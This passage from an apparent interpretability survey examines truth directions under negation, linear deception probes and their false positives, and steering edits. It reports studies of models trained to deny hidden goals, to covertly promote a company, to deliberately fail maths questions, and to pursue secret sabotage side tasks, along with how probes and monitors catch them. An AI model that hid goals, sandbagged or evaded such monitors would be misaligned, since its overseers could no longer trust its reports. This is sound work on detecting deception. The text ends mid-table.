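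The boundary between the slow features and the rest depends partly on the researchers' choices. They decided that a fifth of the features should be slow, and the Matryoshka SAE, trained on the same hidden states with the same split, showed no comparable division. The boundary also moved when they compared each token with a random earlier one instead of the previous one. Accuracy rose by 11 points on the individual question, fell by 10 on word class, and fell slightly on the subject. If the loss were finding a fixed boundary between meaning and grammar, the longer time span should have raised accuracy on the subject as well as the question.

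## Truth directions and negation

A paraphrase of a true statement is also true, so a model's representation of truth should not depend on wording. Researchers have looked for a truth direction, meaning a direction in the model's hidden states that separates true statements from false ones. Negation is a hard test for such a direction because adding *not* changes a statement by only one word but reverses its truth value.

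### From true and false statements to a direction

*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) uses simple statements such as "The city of Sevastopol is in Ukraine" (true) and "The city of Baghdad is in China" (false). Marks and Tegmark chose the wrong countries at random, in proportion to how often each country appeared in the true statements. A statement that ends in "China" is therefore about as likely to be true as any other, so a probe can't succeed just by learning which countries appear more often in false statements.

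They ran the statements through Llama 2 models and saved the hidden state at the final full stop. The simplest truth direction is the difference between two averages:

*d* = (mean hidden state of true statements) − (mean hidden state of false statements)

The classifier subtracts the overall mean from a new statement's hidden state and projects the result onto *d*. It labels the statement true if the projection is positive.

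They had chosen the full stop using activation patching. They gave the model the prompt "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:" and replaced some of its hidden states with those from the same prompt about Toronto. In Llama 2 13B, three groups of states affected the answer: those at the city's name, those at the end of the statement, and those at the end of the prompt, just before the answer. The second group seemed most likely to represent whether the whole statement was true.

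The resulting directions worked on other topics. In the 13B and 70B models, probes trained only on comparisons such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" and the matching sentences about *smaller* correctly classified over 95% of statements about Spanish translations. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) repeated the test with a classifier that used only the wording, and the classifier scored 0.49, about the same as guessing, so shared words can't explain the result.

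Marks and Tegmark also tested whether the direction affects the model's output. They added *d* to the hidden states of false statements about Spanish words and measured how far the model's answer moved towards "TRUE", on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means as much confidence as for a true statement. In Llama 2 13B, adding the direction from the city statements scored 0.77, and subtracting it from true statements scored 0.90. The direction from a logistic regression probe trained on the same cities scored only 0.13 and 0.19, although the two probes classified the Spanish statements about equally well.

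But a direction unrelated to truth, derived from ordinary text that ended in either a likely or an unlikely word, also did well, scoring 0.70 and 0.54. The statements in this test were all affirmative, and their truth correlated at 0.95 with the probability the model assigned them, so the test can't distinguish a truth direction from a direction for expected text. Negated statements could separate the two, because "France" is a likely word after "The city of Paris is not in" but makes the statement false.

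### Two directions instead of one

In 2023 the philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann found that existing truth probes failed on negated statements. They argued that the probes might be detecting something that accompanies truth in the training data rather than truth itself. Marks and Tegmark's results on Llama 2 13B may help explain the failure. In early layers, true city statements separated from false ones along one direction, and their negations did so along the opposite direction. In later layers the two directions became perpendicular and eventually aligned.

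Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, in *Truth is Universal* (2024), explained the failure with two directions. In their model, the hidden state of a statement is

*h* = *μ* + *τG* + *τsP*

where *μ* is the average for statements of the same topic and form. The number *τ* is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and *s* is +1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. *G* is the general truth direction, which works the same way in both kinds of sentence. *P* is the polarity-dependent direction, whose contribution changes sign when the sentence contains *not*.

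True and false statements therefore separate along *G* + *P* when they are affirmative and along *G* − *P* when they are negated. A probe trained only on affirmative statements learns *G* + *P*, so its success on negated statements depends on whether *G* or *P* is larger.

Suppose *G* and *P* are perpendicular and each hidden state is written as a pair of numbers, with the general part first. The table uses invented numbers to compare two models. In the first, *G* has length 1, *P* has length 3, and the probe's direction is (1, 3). In the second, the lengths are swapped and the probe's direction is (3, 1). A positive score means "true".

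| Statement | Truth | State if *P* is larger | Score | State if *G* is larger | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | true | (1, 3) | 10 | (3, 1) | 10 |
| Paris is in Japan | false | (−1, −3) | −10 | (−3, −1) | −10 |
| Paris is not in Japan | true | (1, −3) | −8 | (3, −1) | 8 |
| Paris is not in France | false | (−1, 3) | 8 | (−3, 1) | −8 |

The probe classifies every affirmative statement correctly in both models. On negated statements, it gets every answer wrong if *P* is longer than *G* and every answer right if *G* is longer. If they were the same length, *G* + *P* and *G* − *P* would be perpendicular and the probe would do no better than chance on negated statements. As *G* grows relative to *P*, the formula gives, in turn, the opposite, perpendicular and aligned directions that Marks and Tegmark saw.

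Training on both affirmative and negated statements solves the problem. Averaging the affirmative direction (1, 3) with the negated direction (1, −3) gives (1, 0), which is *G* alone. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a classifier that Bürger and colleagues built on this idea. The classifier uses one direction to predict truth across both kinds of statement and another to predict whether a statement is negated. It classified simple statements with 94% accuracy.

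Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, found the same reversal in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a much smaller model. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5, and an AUROC of 0 means that every false statement scores higher than every true one. A direction derived from affirmative statements had an AUROC of 0.981 on other affirmative statements but 0.079 on negated ones, while the general direction had 0.954 on the negated ones.

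It is less certain that *G* is a single feature in the model. A reader raised this under a blog post about the paper, also titled *Truth is Universal*. Bürger agreed that *G* could be a combination of other features, and pointed to how well it worked on new topics and types of statement. A direction can also have a high AUROC and still be an unreliable detector. *Social Priors* (2026) fitted the general direction on Qwen3-32B, where it perfectly separated true from false statements, both affirmative and negated. Across 15 models, its median AUROC on 200 new statements was 0.96. Yet when the threshold was set so that 1% of false statements passed as true, it typically recognised just half of the true ones.

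### How the balance changes across layers

Bürger and colleagues analysed one layer of each model. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) trained a probe at each of the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using the city statements from Marks and Tegmark.

The probes were almost perfect on affirmative statements from layer 4 onwards. The same probes had an AUROC near 0 on negated statements in layers 4 to 10, so they systematically classified true negations as false and false ones as true. They began to classify the negated statements correctly in the middle layers.

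Poulis and colleagues then measured how much of the truth-related variation in the hidden states lay along each of the two directions. At layer 7, the polarity-dependent direction accounted for about 0.38 and the general direction for about 0.1. At layer 12, the layer Bürger and colleagues had studied, each accounted for about 0.33. By layer 16, the general direction accounted for more than the polarity-dependent direction, whose share was falling.

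This fits the formula well. Variation grows with the square of a direction's length, so *P* was about twice as long as *G* at layer 7, and a probe trained on affirmative statements should indeed reverse. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-direction picture describes a stage in the model's processing rather than a permanent feature of how it represents truth. That seems right for this model, though the formula still holds in the later layers, with a small *P*. The two directions covered only about half of the truth-related variation at layer 7 and about two thirds at layer 12.

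### What the early probes detect

Poulis and colleagues suggest that probes in the early layers "may capture surface features rather than truth", and they name sentence polarity as the main such feature. Their results count against the simple account that the model handles form first and meaning later, even though this suggestion would fit it.

Polarity is whether a sentence contains *not*. A probe trained on affirmative statements has no examples of *not* in its training data. A probe that responded only to polarity would give all negated statements the same score, so its AUROC on them would be 0.5. To get an AUROC near 0, a probe has to distinguish "Paris is not in France" from "Paris is not in Japan", which requires information about which cities are in which countries.

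The name "polarity-dependent direction" contributes to the confusion. In the table above, the second number in each of the first model's pairs is positive for statements about France and negative for statements about Japan, with or without *not*. In these sentences, *P* tracks whether the city and the country match.

So an early probe may be detecting that Paris and France go together, before the model has applied *not*. Neither study tested this inference directly. Marks and Tegmark similarly suggested that the early layers of Llama 2 13B might represent something like "close association" before the model represents truth. If so, the early layers already hold part of the statement's meaning but lack the effect of *not*.

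Wording may contribute a little to the reversal on city statements, but it doesn't seem to explain all of it. *How High Is 0.6?* trained its wording classifier on the affirmative statements and tested it on the negated ones, where it scored 0.35, which is below chance but far from a complete reversal. Wording explains the reversal much better for comparisons of numbers. The same classifier, trained on sentences with *larger* and tested on sentences with *smaller*, scored 0.00. It could have learned that a sentence beginning with "ninety-five is" is usually true, which is the opposite of the right rule for sentences with *smaller*. The Llama 2 13B probe scored only slightly higher, at 0.07.

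Association could mean that the early layers represent where Paris is, or only that the two names often occur together in text. The layers might also register that "France" was an expected word. All three would produce the same reversal. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) argues that finding out what a truth probe measures requires test cases for which the possible explanations predict different results. One such case would be "France is in Paris". The names are associated but the statement is false, so a probe that relied on association should classify it as true.

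The later layers need a harder test too. The negated city statements all follow the pattern "The city of Paris is not in Japan", where *not* is always in the same place and applies to the only claim in the sentence. A model could classify these correctly by reversing the truth value whenever *not* appears, without working out what the word applies to. That shortcut would wrongly label "The city of Paris, which is not in Japan, is in France" as false. Success on the simple pattern is therefore good evidence that the model has combined *not* with the facts, but much weaker evidence that it used the structure of the sentence to do so.

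### Do stronger models handle negation better?

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, attributed the probes' failure on negated statements to the language models. They trained four types of probe on affirmative statements about six topics, including cities, animals and chemical elements, and tested them on the negated versions.

| Model | Topics on which the probes transferred to negations |
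|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0 of 6 |
| Llama 2 13B | 4 of 6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 of 6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5 of 6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 6 of 6 |

In the more capable models, the type of probe made almost no difference. Bao and colleagues conclude that Levinstein and Herrmann were wrong to blame the probes, and that weaker models don't represent truth consistently across negation. They also checked that the probes weren't creating the direction. On animal statements, probes scored 1.0 with the trained Llama 3.1 8B but only 0.50 to 0.58 with the same model given random weights.

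They set a low bar for success, counting any AUROC above 0.5. They used only one layer per model, the one where true and false statements were easiest to separate. For Llama 3.1 8B that was layer 12, which is about where Poulis and colleagues found the two directions equally strong in the Instruct version. The formula therefore predicts results close to chance there, with some topics above and some below. Four topics out of six is roughly the expected result, even if the model represents truth well a few layers later.

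The choice of layer may not explain everything, because the 70B models did better even though Bao and colleagues tested them at a similar relative depth, layer 33 of 80. Larger models may combine *not* with the rest of the sentence earlier in their processing, or may do so more reliably. But strong transfer doesn't seem to require a large model. Poulis and colleagues found it among simple city statements, their negations and pairs joined by *and* in all four of their models, the smallest of which has about 2 billion parameters. Repeating the test at every layer of Llama 2 7B would show whether that model lacks a general truth direction or Bao and colleagues looked for it at too early a layer.

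### Counting and arithmetic

City statements require the model to recall a fact. Poulis and colleagues also tried statements whose truth the model has to compute, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list of five cities.

A probe trained and tested on these statements reached an AUROC of only about 0.82, and the signal appeared later than it did for simple facts. Probes were almost perfect on lists of two cities, probably because the model can check each city separately without counting. Performance dropped as soon as the lists had three cities. A probe trained on two-city lists scored 0.57 on five-city lists, barely better than guessing.

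Arithmetic gave a similar result. Probes on the later layers could recognise correct equations with one operation, such as "37 + 15 = 52". True and false equations with two or three operations were hard to separate, and a probe trained on two operations scored below 0.65 on three.

Poulis and colleagues take this as a limit on truth directions. It could also be a limit on the models, which may be unable to count the cities or solve the equation by the time they reach the full stop, leaving no judgement for a probe to find. The researchers didn't compare the probes with the models' own answers, so they can't tell which explanation is right. The harder statements are also longer, which may contribute to the result.

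At layer 25 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a probe trained on equations with one operation had an average AUROC of 0.96 on the city statements, including the negated ones. An equation shares almost no vocabulary or grammar with "The city of Paris is not in Australia", so this probe must be using something that doesn't depend on either. This is the best evidence among the results for this model that its later layers represent correctness separately from form.

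### Asking the model to judge the statement

In most of these experiments the model only reads a statement. Poulis and colleagues also tested statements with the question "Is the following correct?" before them and the word "Answer:" after them. For the city statements, the truth directions with and without this instruction were nearly perpendicular in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and in some layers probes trained without the instruction did much worse on statements with it. Directions from differently worded instructions were close to each other.

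With the instruction, probes trained on arithmetic transferred better to the city statements. Probes trained on equations with one operation scored 1.0, and those trained on equations with two operations, which had transferred weakly without the instruction, scored 0.96. In the Gemma models, however, transfer from the counting statements improved most.

The control experiments suggest that the full effect requires both the question and the cue to answer it. When Poulis and colleagues kept the question but removed the final "Answer:", the truth directions stayed close to the original ones. When they kept "Answer:" but replaced the question with "Read the following sentence", the directions changed less than with both parts present, and transfer between tasks was much the same as with no instruction.

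At that point the model is about to write "yes" or "no", so the hidden state may represent its coming answer as well as, or instead of, the statement's truth. A direction for "yes" would transfer easily from equations to cities, because the answer is the same word in both. This is an inference, but it makes the transfer without instructions more informative, because the model then has no question to answer.

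Other kinds of context also change the direction. In *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026), Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma compared truth directions with and without added context in four models. The two directions were roughly perpendicular in the early layers and converged in the middle ones. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) proposes that a model has many truth directions, some specific to one domain and others that work across all domains. On that view, the training statements determine which direction a probe finds, and a probe trained on affirmative sentences about cities is unlikely to find the most general one.

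## Whether deception detectors respond to intent or to wording

A deception detector needs more than a truth direction, because people can say something false by mistake or mislead others with a true statement.

### A lie and a recital

The sentence "My grandmother had urgent surgery last week" comes from a test in *Position* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026), a critique of research on human-like misbehaviour in AI. A student whose grandmother is healthy is lying when they use it as an excuse, but an actor reciting it in a rehearsal is not, nor is a student whose grandmother really had the operation. The words are identical, so a detector given only the sentence can't tell these cases apart.

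Whether a sentence is false depends on what it says, and a liar also knows that it is false. Deceptive wording is vocabulary, tone or subject matter that often accompanies lies, such as excuses and secrets. Intent to deceive is the aim of making somebody believe something false. It doesn't require a false statement, since a student with late homework could mention a real operation and let the teacher wrongly conclude that it caused the delay.

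Researchers disagree about whether a deception detector should respond to intent or to wording. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) defines a lie as a false statement that the speaker believes to be false, whatever its purpose. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) points out that actors and authors knowingly say false things but expect their audience to know it is fiction. A model that follows an instruction to play a deceptive character may likewise have no intent to deceive for a detector to find.

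### Training on honest and deceptive instructions

In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues looked for a direction that represents deception in Llama 3.3 70B. They began each training example with the instruction "Pretend you are an honest person making statements about the world" or the same instruction about a deceptive person, then inserted the same statement as the model's response in both cases, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth". They left out the last five tokens of each statement so that the probe's training data excluded the words that make the statement true or false.

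The probe learned to predict which instruction the model had received, using the hidden states of one layer. To score a new response, they averaged the probe's reading over the response's *n* tokens:

score = (1/*n*) Σₜ *w* · *h*ₜ

where *w* is the probe's direction and *h*ₜ is the hidden state at token *t*. According to Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, the probe's AUROC was above 0.96 on tests such as concealing insider trading and deliberately underperforming on a safety evaluation.

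The original paper also reported that the probe caught 96% of deceptive responses in a role-play test, at a threshold meant to flag only 1% of ordinary responses. When Cooney and colleagues repeated the experiment, they found that the released code had calculated this threshold from individual tokens instead of whole responses. With the error corrected, the probe caught 73.2%.

The wording of the responses can't explain the probe's success in training, because each statement appears after each of the two instructions. But the instructions differ, and attention heads can carry information about them to the tokens of the response. The probe could have learned to detect an intent to deceive, the role of a deceptive person, or just the word *deceptive* earlier in the text. It also succeeds with insider trading, so it is unlikely to be responding only to that word. To tell whether it detects intent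 or role-play, researchers need honest responses that resemble lies.

### Sarcasm, games and rehearsals

Gupta and colleagues ran this kind of test on two of the Llama probes, the one trained on paired instructions and one trained on a role-play dataset in which the model plays characters with a reason to lie. The new prompts led the model to write false or deceptive-sounding text that wasn't meant to fool anybody. Every response counted as honest, so any that a probe flagged was a false positive.

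In the sarcasm test, for example, the model ironically called the Mona Lisa an unknown masterpiece. In a game of "wrong answers only", it described the Eiffel Tower as a trellis for dancing vines. It also played an alien and a medieval farmer, who both had limited knowledge. For the last three tests, the researchers took deceptive lines from the role-play dataset and had the model recite them as an actor, reword them as a writing assistant or translate them into Spanish.

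| Test | What the response shares with a lie | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | Literally false content | 87–100% |
| Wrong answers only | False content | 87–100% |
| Recital | A liar's exact words | 87–100% |
| Medieval farmer | False content that the character believes | 4% (instruction probe), 96% (role-play probe) |
| Alien | Invented character, sometimes false content | Below 36% |
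| Paraphrase | A lie's content in new words | Below 36% |
| Translation | A lie's content in Spanish | Below 36% |

A set of counterfactual statements also had a rate between 87 and 100%. Gupta and colleagues conclude that these probes don't detect intent to deceive. They suggest that the probes respond to role-play, incorrect information or text related to deception. They don't extend this conclusion to other probes or models.

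The high rates are strong evidence that these probes do not detect intent, though the exact figures depend on the threshold. If the researchers used the original threshold, the stricter one from Cooney and colleagues would probably lower some of the rates.

The low rates are harder to interpret. In the published example, the alien correctly names Russia as the largest country, so some of the alien's responses contained nothing false for the probes to detect. The paraphrases and translations came with harmless commentary, such as a remark that the new version keeps the original tone, and this commentary lowers the average score. For example, if a 12-token lie scores 3 at every token and 48 tokens of commentary each score −1, the lie alone averages 3, but the whole response averages (36 − 48)/60 = −0.2.

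### Syntax, framing and falsehood

Gupta and colleagues describe the probes as sensitive to "surface cues", but their tests involve at least three different things, only some of which are on the surface.

The tests provide little evidence about syntax, because none of them changed only a sentence's structure. The recital kept the grammar and the words of the original lie. The paraphrases changed the wording, but they also changed the model's role and added commentary. A test of syntax would compare the scores for "I checked every invoice" and "Every invoice was checked by me", told as the same lie in the same situation.

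The recital is the clearest case of a probe responding to topic or framing. The system prompt gives the model the role of an actor and describes the line as a fabricated excuse, so both the role-play and the subject of deception could trigger the probe. The subject alone may not be enough to trigger it, since the probes flagged paraphrases and translations of similar lines much less often.

In the sarcasm test and the game, the content is false but nobody is trying to deceive. Recognising that the Eiffel Tower is not a trellis requires knowledge about the tower, so a probe that flags the sentence because it is false is responding to meaning rather than wording, even though it wrongly classifies the sentence as deceptive. But the game doesn't prove that the probes detect falsehood, because they could be responding to the prompt's mention of wrong answers or to the extravagant style of the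 responses. A plain error like "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome", in a game with a neutral name, would be a better test.

The instruction probe flagged at least 87% of the responses in the game but only 4% of the farmer's. The farmer's claim that the human eye can see evil spirits is false, but the character believes it, whereas a player of the game knows the answers are wrong. The probe may be detecting statements that the speaker knows to be false, whether or not they are meant to deceive. This explanation is tentative because the subject matter also differed and the role-play probe flagged 96% of the farmer's responses.

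### Different probes for different deceptions

Natarajan and colleagues tested how much a probe depends on the instructions used to train it. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 57 pairs of honest and dishonest instructions. Sixteen pairs described kinds of deception such as evasion, forgery and white lies, 7 were controls such as jokes, and 34 worded the contrast between honesty and dishonesty in various ways. They then trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the instructions, the layer, the training statements and the choice of tokens.

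The instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in the probes' AUROC, compared with 2.7% for the layer and 2.5% for the training statements. In Llama 3.3 70B, the instructions accounted for 71.0%. Natarajan and colleagues conclude that the probes capture deceptive intent rather than content.

That conclusion goes further than the evidence. Every statement appears after both the honest and the dishonest instruction, so a probe can't use the statements to tell the two instructions apart. Changing the statements was therefore unlikely to matter much. The instructions differ in intent, framing and vocabulary, and any of these could produce the large effect.

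Six of the probes, for evasion, exaggeration, false alarms, forgery, tricks and white lies, gave scores that correlated with each other at *r* = 0.84 to 0.97 despite their different instructions. They therefore can't depend much on the exact words of their own instructions. They could still share a mistake, such as classifying fiction as deception, which the original probe often did. The control probes formed a separate group, which is some evidence that the six share something specific to deception.

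No single probe worked well on all ten datasets. The original instructions from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues gave a mean AUROC of 0.689, and the best single alternative reached 0.721. Choosing the best kind of deception for each dataset raised the mean to 0.797. That figure is somewhat inflated because the researchers chose each probe on the same data they used to test it. Still, the best probe on one half of a dataset was also the best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance.

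On one dataset, which gives the model a role with a reason to lie, the original probe had an AUROC of 0.374. It tended to rank honest answers as more deceptive than lies, much as truth probes can reverse on negated statements. In one example, the model played a Boeing spokesperson and truthfully answered a question about known software problems in the 737 MAX. The original probe flagged this answer, while a probe trained on instructions about overt lies did not. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the original probe may score honest answers as deceptive when the role calls for a lie, which would mean it responds to framing. The best probe reached only 0.697 on this dataset.

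### The same reply, true or false

The best evidence that a probe can do more than recognise wording comes from *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026). The paper aims to detect knowing falsehoods (statements that the model itself believes to be false) rather than intent.

They trained their probes on 163,016 conversations. In most of these, the assistant answers honestly or deceptively, and the user then asks something like "Did you answer accurately?" A "Yes" is true after an honest answer and false after a deceptive one. In 39,250 conversations the final reply is a fixed text that occurs under both labels, so a probe has to use what came before it. Besides linear probes, they trained larger ones, including the axial probe, a small transformer that reads six layers at all the tokens of the last question and reply.

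One test uses multiple-choice questions that the model answers the same way ten times out of ten. The researchers then add a hint about the answer key, which either agrees with the model's answer or points to a different one. They keep the cases in which the model follows the hint without mentioning it in its visible answer. They then ask whether the model would have given the same answer without the hint, and write the model's reply themselves.

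| | Honest case | Deceptive case |
|---|---|---|
| Answer without a hint | C | C |
| Option marked in the hint | C | D |
| Answer with the hint | C | D |
| Would the answer be the same without the key? | "Yes." (true) | "Yes." (false) |

For most models, the private reasoning, which often mentions the hint, was also removed. The axial probe's AUROC was close to 1 in Qwen3.5 models with at least 9 billion parameters. At a threshold set in advance, it caught 53 to 97% of the lies in these models and in three others (Nemotron-3 Super, Nemotron-3 Ultra and Kimi K3), and flagged at most 7% of the honest replies. Without the reasoning, the linear probes and a simple neural network caught at most 42% of the lies. In two small models, Qwen3.5-2B and Nemotron-3 Nano, the larger probes flagged between 20 and 97% of the honest replies, which would make these probes useless.

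The final question and reply are the same in both cases, so their wording can't explain these results. The earlier text still differs, because the hint names a different letter and the model argues for a different option. In the deceptive case, the model has usually defended an answer it would otherwise reject. A probe could detect the bad answer without detecting that the later "Yes" is a lie. To rule this out, researchers could test wrong answers the model gives even without a hint, since "Yes" would then be true. The dataset may already contain some, because the researchers selected questions for consistent answers rather than correct ones.

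### Denying a hidden goal

Another test uses eight versions of Qwen3.6-27B trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. One invents academic citations, and another assumes that the user is a woman. The same denial can be a lie from one model and true from another. In one such comparison, the axial probe separated the lies from the true denials with an AUROC of 0.995. But the two models have different weights, which could affect their hidden states in ways unrelated to lying.

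Hollinsworth and colleagues avoided this problem by training a single model to behave in two ways. If the system prompt lists the user as an enterprise customer, the model promotes a fictional company called Bird Labs and denies doing so. If the prompt lists the user as a free customer, the model has no such goal. The two prompts differ only in the name of the customer tier.

The probe flagged 94% of the denials about Bird Labs to enterprise customers, which were false, and 2% of those to free customers, which were true. The probe must respond to the combination of customer type and topic, which determines whether the denial is true. Neither explains the difference alone, because the probe flagged at most 2% of the model's honest denials of other goals to enterprise customers, and free customers asked about Bird Labs too. The topic had some influence, since denials about Bird Labs to free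 customers scored higher than denials of other goals (AUROC 0.75).

The probe might detect that the goal is active rather than that the denial is false. In training, the model also learned to admit its goal when an enterprise customer gives a password, and these admissions can be used to check this. A probe for falsehoods should score them as honest, even though the goal is active.

The AUROC was lower for the other seven models: between 0.90 and 0.94 for four, 0.81 and 0.83 for the two with assumptions about the user's gender, and 0.63 for one that deliberately fails maths questions in English. The last figure rose to 0.93 when the conversation already contained an example of the behaviour, so without one the model may not have connected the question with its own behaviour. The lies and honest denials in these tests also concern different goals, so the detector could be responding to topic.

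These results are still much better than those Cooney and colleagues reported for the same seven types of model. Their version of the probe by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues averaged 52% accuracy over lies and honest answers, where guessing gives 50%. However, Hollinsworth and colleagues did about as well without a probe, by asking each model whether it had responded truthfully and comparing the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". This method had a median AUROC of 0.913 across all eight models, compared with 0.908 for the axial probe.

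### Censored answers and secret tasks

Wording is a more plausible explanation for the results on politically sensitive questions. Models developed in China answered the same question truthfully on some attempts and falsely on others, and the probes separated the two kinds of answer with an AUROC of at least 0.98 in all but the smallest model. But the truthful and false answers use different words. The truthful answers also came from only 2 to 22 of the 90 questions, depending on the model, so the probes could have relied partly on topic.

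In tests with software agents, the model's system prompt contained instructions to complete a secret side task while working for a user. The best probe distinguished steps taken after the side task had begun from earlier steps and from honest runs, with an AUROC of 0.987. The best monitor using only the agent's visible text and actions reached 0.977. The same secret instructions were already in the prompt during the earlier steps, so the probe can't have relied on those instructions alone. It could still have used differences between the actions. That would be acceptable in a sabotage monitor, but it means the result doesn't show that the probe detects deception.

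### Controls for a deception detector

A test needs to match the wording of the context as well as the response. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues matched the responses but not the instructions, and the hint test matched the last question and reply but not the earlier answer. The Bird Labs test comes closest to matching both, because its two prompts differ in one word and the researchers measured the effects of that word and of the topic separately. Testing the sentence about the grandmother would require a similar set of cases, in which the same line appears as a lie, as a true excuse and as a recital.

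A paraphrase test should keep the lie and the situation fixed while changing the words or the grammar. Cooney and colleagues compared probes based on three follow-up questions, which asked whether the model had lied, been honest or given a truthful answer. The probes' median accuracy was 82%, 79% and 79%, but in DeepSeek-V3.2 accuracy ranged from 73% to 87%. Because they trained a new probe for each question, these results don't show how well a fixed probe would work when the wording changes. Hollinsworth and colleagues kept their probes fixed. In the agent tests, switching between three questions changed a probe's AUROC by up to 0.33 in Qwen3.5-2B, but by at most 0.06 in the larger Qwen3.5 models. Their questions differed in meaning as well as wording, so this isn't a pure paraphrase test either.

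Tests in other languages need both lies and honest statements. Natarajan and colleagues worked only in English, and the Spanish translations in the stress tests all counted as honest. A low false-positive rate on Spanish text could mean that a probe correctly treats translation as honest, or that it doesn't work in Spanish at all. Measuring how many Spanish lies it catches at the same threshold would distinguish the two.

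Besides sarcasm and fiction, tests of deception detectors should include other honest text that uses the vocabulary of deception, such as a confession ("I lied about the invoices") or an accurate description of a fraud. They should also include sincere mistakes, which are false although the writer believes them, and lies in calm, ordinary language, which don't sound deceptive.

Researchers should also fix the threshold before they run any of these controls, because a probe with a high AUROC can still miss many lies. For the hidden-goal model that secretly promotes itself, the axial probe had an AUROC of 0.90 but caught only 17% of the lies when the threshold was set to flag at most 2% of honest denials.

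## Editing representations tied to values or deception

A deception detector only reads hidden states, whereas an edit changes them to alter the model's behaviour. The edit also changes whatever else the edited direction encodes. If a model has learned to associate a behaviour with the form of a sentence, a direction for that behaviour may also encode the form.

### Answers that depend on sentence form

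For example, in *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025), a trained model that answers "France" to "Where is Paris located?" also answers "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has the same part-of-speech template but makes no sense.

To find out how this happens, they fine-tuned OLMo 2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters on facts from Wikipedia, using a different template for each subject area. A fact about countries might read "Paris is generally understood to have a fundamental association with France". Every template states only that two things are related, so its meaning doesn't indicate the subject area. They then tested the models on facts written in their usual template and in a template from another area. The table shows the accuracy of the 13B model.

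| Wording of the prompt | Template from the same area | Template from another area |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| Synonyms | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| Antonyms | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Random words of the same classes | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Paraphrase with a new structure | 0.84 | 0.50 |

Shaib and colleagues found that accuracy fell from 0.94 to 0.40 when the template came from another area, although the sentence meant much the same. Replacing words with antonyms, which breaks the meaning, had almost no effect when the template came from the same area. They conclude that syntax can override meaning.

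The random-word prompts complicate this conclusion because they also have the right template but did not score well. This suggests that the template alone does not trigger the answer. The antonym prompts are still fluent and may keep some of the original words. The model seems to associate each subject area with familiar phrasing, which includes the template and probably some of the vocabulary.

Shaib and colleagues' evidence from models they didn't fine-tune is weaker. In a sentiment task with synonyms, GPT-4o scored 0.69 on templates from the same area and 0.36 on the others. But they had sorted the templates by whether the model answered correctly with the original wording. A template that had already failed was likely to fail again with synonyms, so much of the gap comes from the sorting. They also found that reliance on sentence form can affect whether a model refuses a harmful request.

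### Removing, scaling and adding

Researchers can remove a direction *v* from a hidden state *h* by subtraction, as in the two-neuron model. They can also scale or add the direction. If *v* has length 1, the formulas are:

Scaling: *h*′ = *h* + (*k* − 1)(*h* · *v*) *v*

Adding: *h*′ = *h* + *αv*

Suppose a token's reading along *v* is 2. Removing the direction makes it 0, scaling with *k* = 0.5 makes it 1, and adding 3*v* makes it 5. Scaling leaves a reading of 0 unchanged, while adding 3*v* raises every token's reading by 3, whether or not the concept is present.

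Adding *αv* also changes the reading along any other direction *u* by *α*(*v* · *u*). If *v* and *u* are unit vectors with a cosine of 0.5, adding 3*v* raises the reading along *u* by 1.5. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls such directions entangled. It gives an example from older word vectors, where "doctor" − "man" + "woman" lands near "nurse", so changing the gender also changes the profession.

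### Four checks

An edit that changes a value should still work when the request is reworded, restructured or translated. If it works only on prompts like those used to find the direction, it may have changed the model's response to their phrasing rather than the value.

The edited model should also write grammatical text. Researchers usually measure perplexity, which is higher when a model is worse at predicting ordinary text, or ask another model to rate coherence. Neither isolates grammar, since perplexity also rises when a model loses facts. Running BLiMP's sentence pairs through the edited model would test grammar more directly.

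An edit should preserve unrelated meaning. For example, reducing a model's flattery should not change the political views it expresses or its answer when asked for the capital of Peru.

Finally, a random edit of the same size should change the behaviour less than the targeted edit does. Any large edit can disrupt a behaviour, and one that makes the model incoherent will also stop it from lying.

### Suppressing a concept

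Partial suppression scales SAE features instead of switching them off. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, tested it on news topics, emotions, word classes and other concepts in Gemma 2 2B and a DeepSeek-R1 model. To suppress a concept *c*, they multiply a feature's activation *x* by 1 − *π*(*x*), where

*π*(*x*) = *p*(*x* | *c*) / Σₘ *p*(*x* | *c*ₘ)

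is the probability that this activation came from *c*, assuming that all the concepts are equally common. Suppose the concept is sport, one of four news topics, and a feature has an activation of 4. If that value is nine times as likely in sports articles as in each of the other topics, *π* is 9/12 and the activation drops to 1. If it is equally likely in all four, *π* is 1/4 and the activation drops only to 3. Values far outside the concept's usual range stay as they are.

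They measure selectivity as the drop in accuracy on the target concept minus the average drop on the other concepts in the dataset. The table shows results for news topics in Gemma, using an SAE with about 65,000 features.

| Edit | Selectivity | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|
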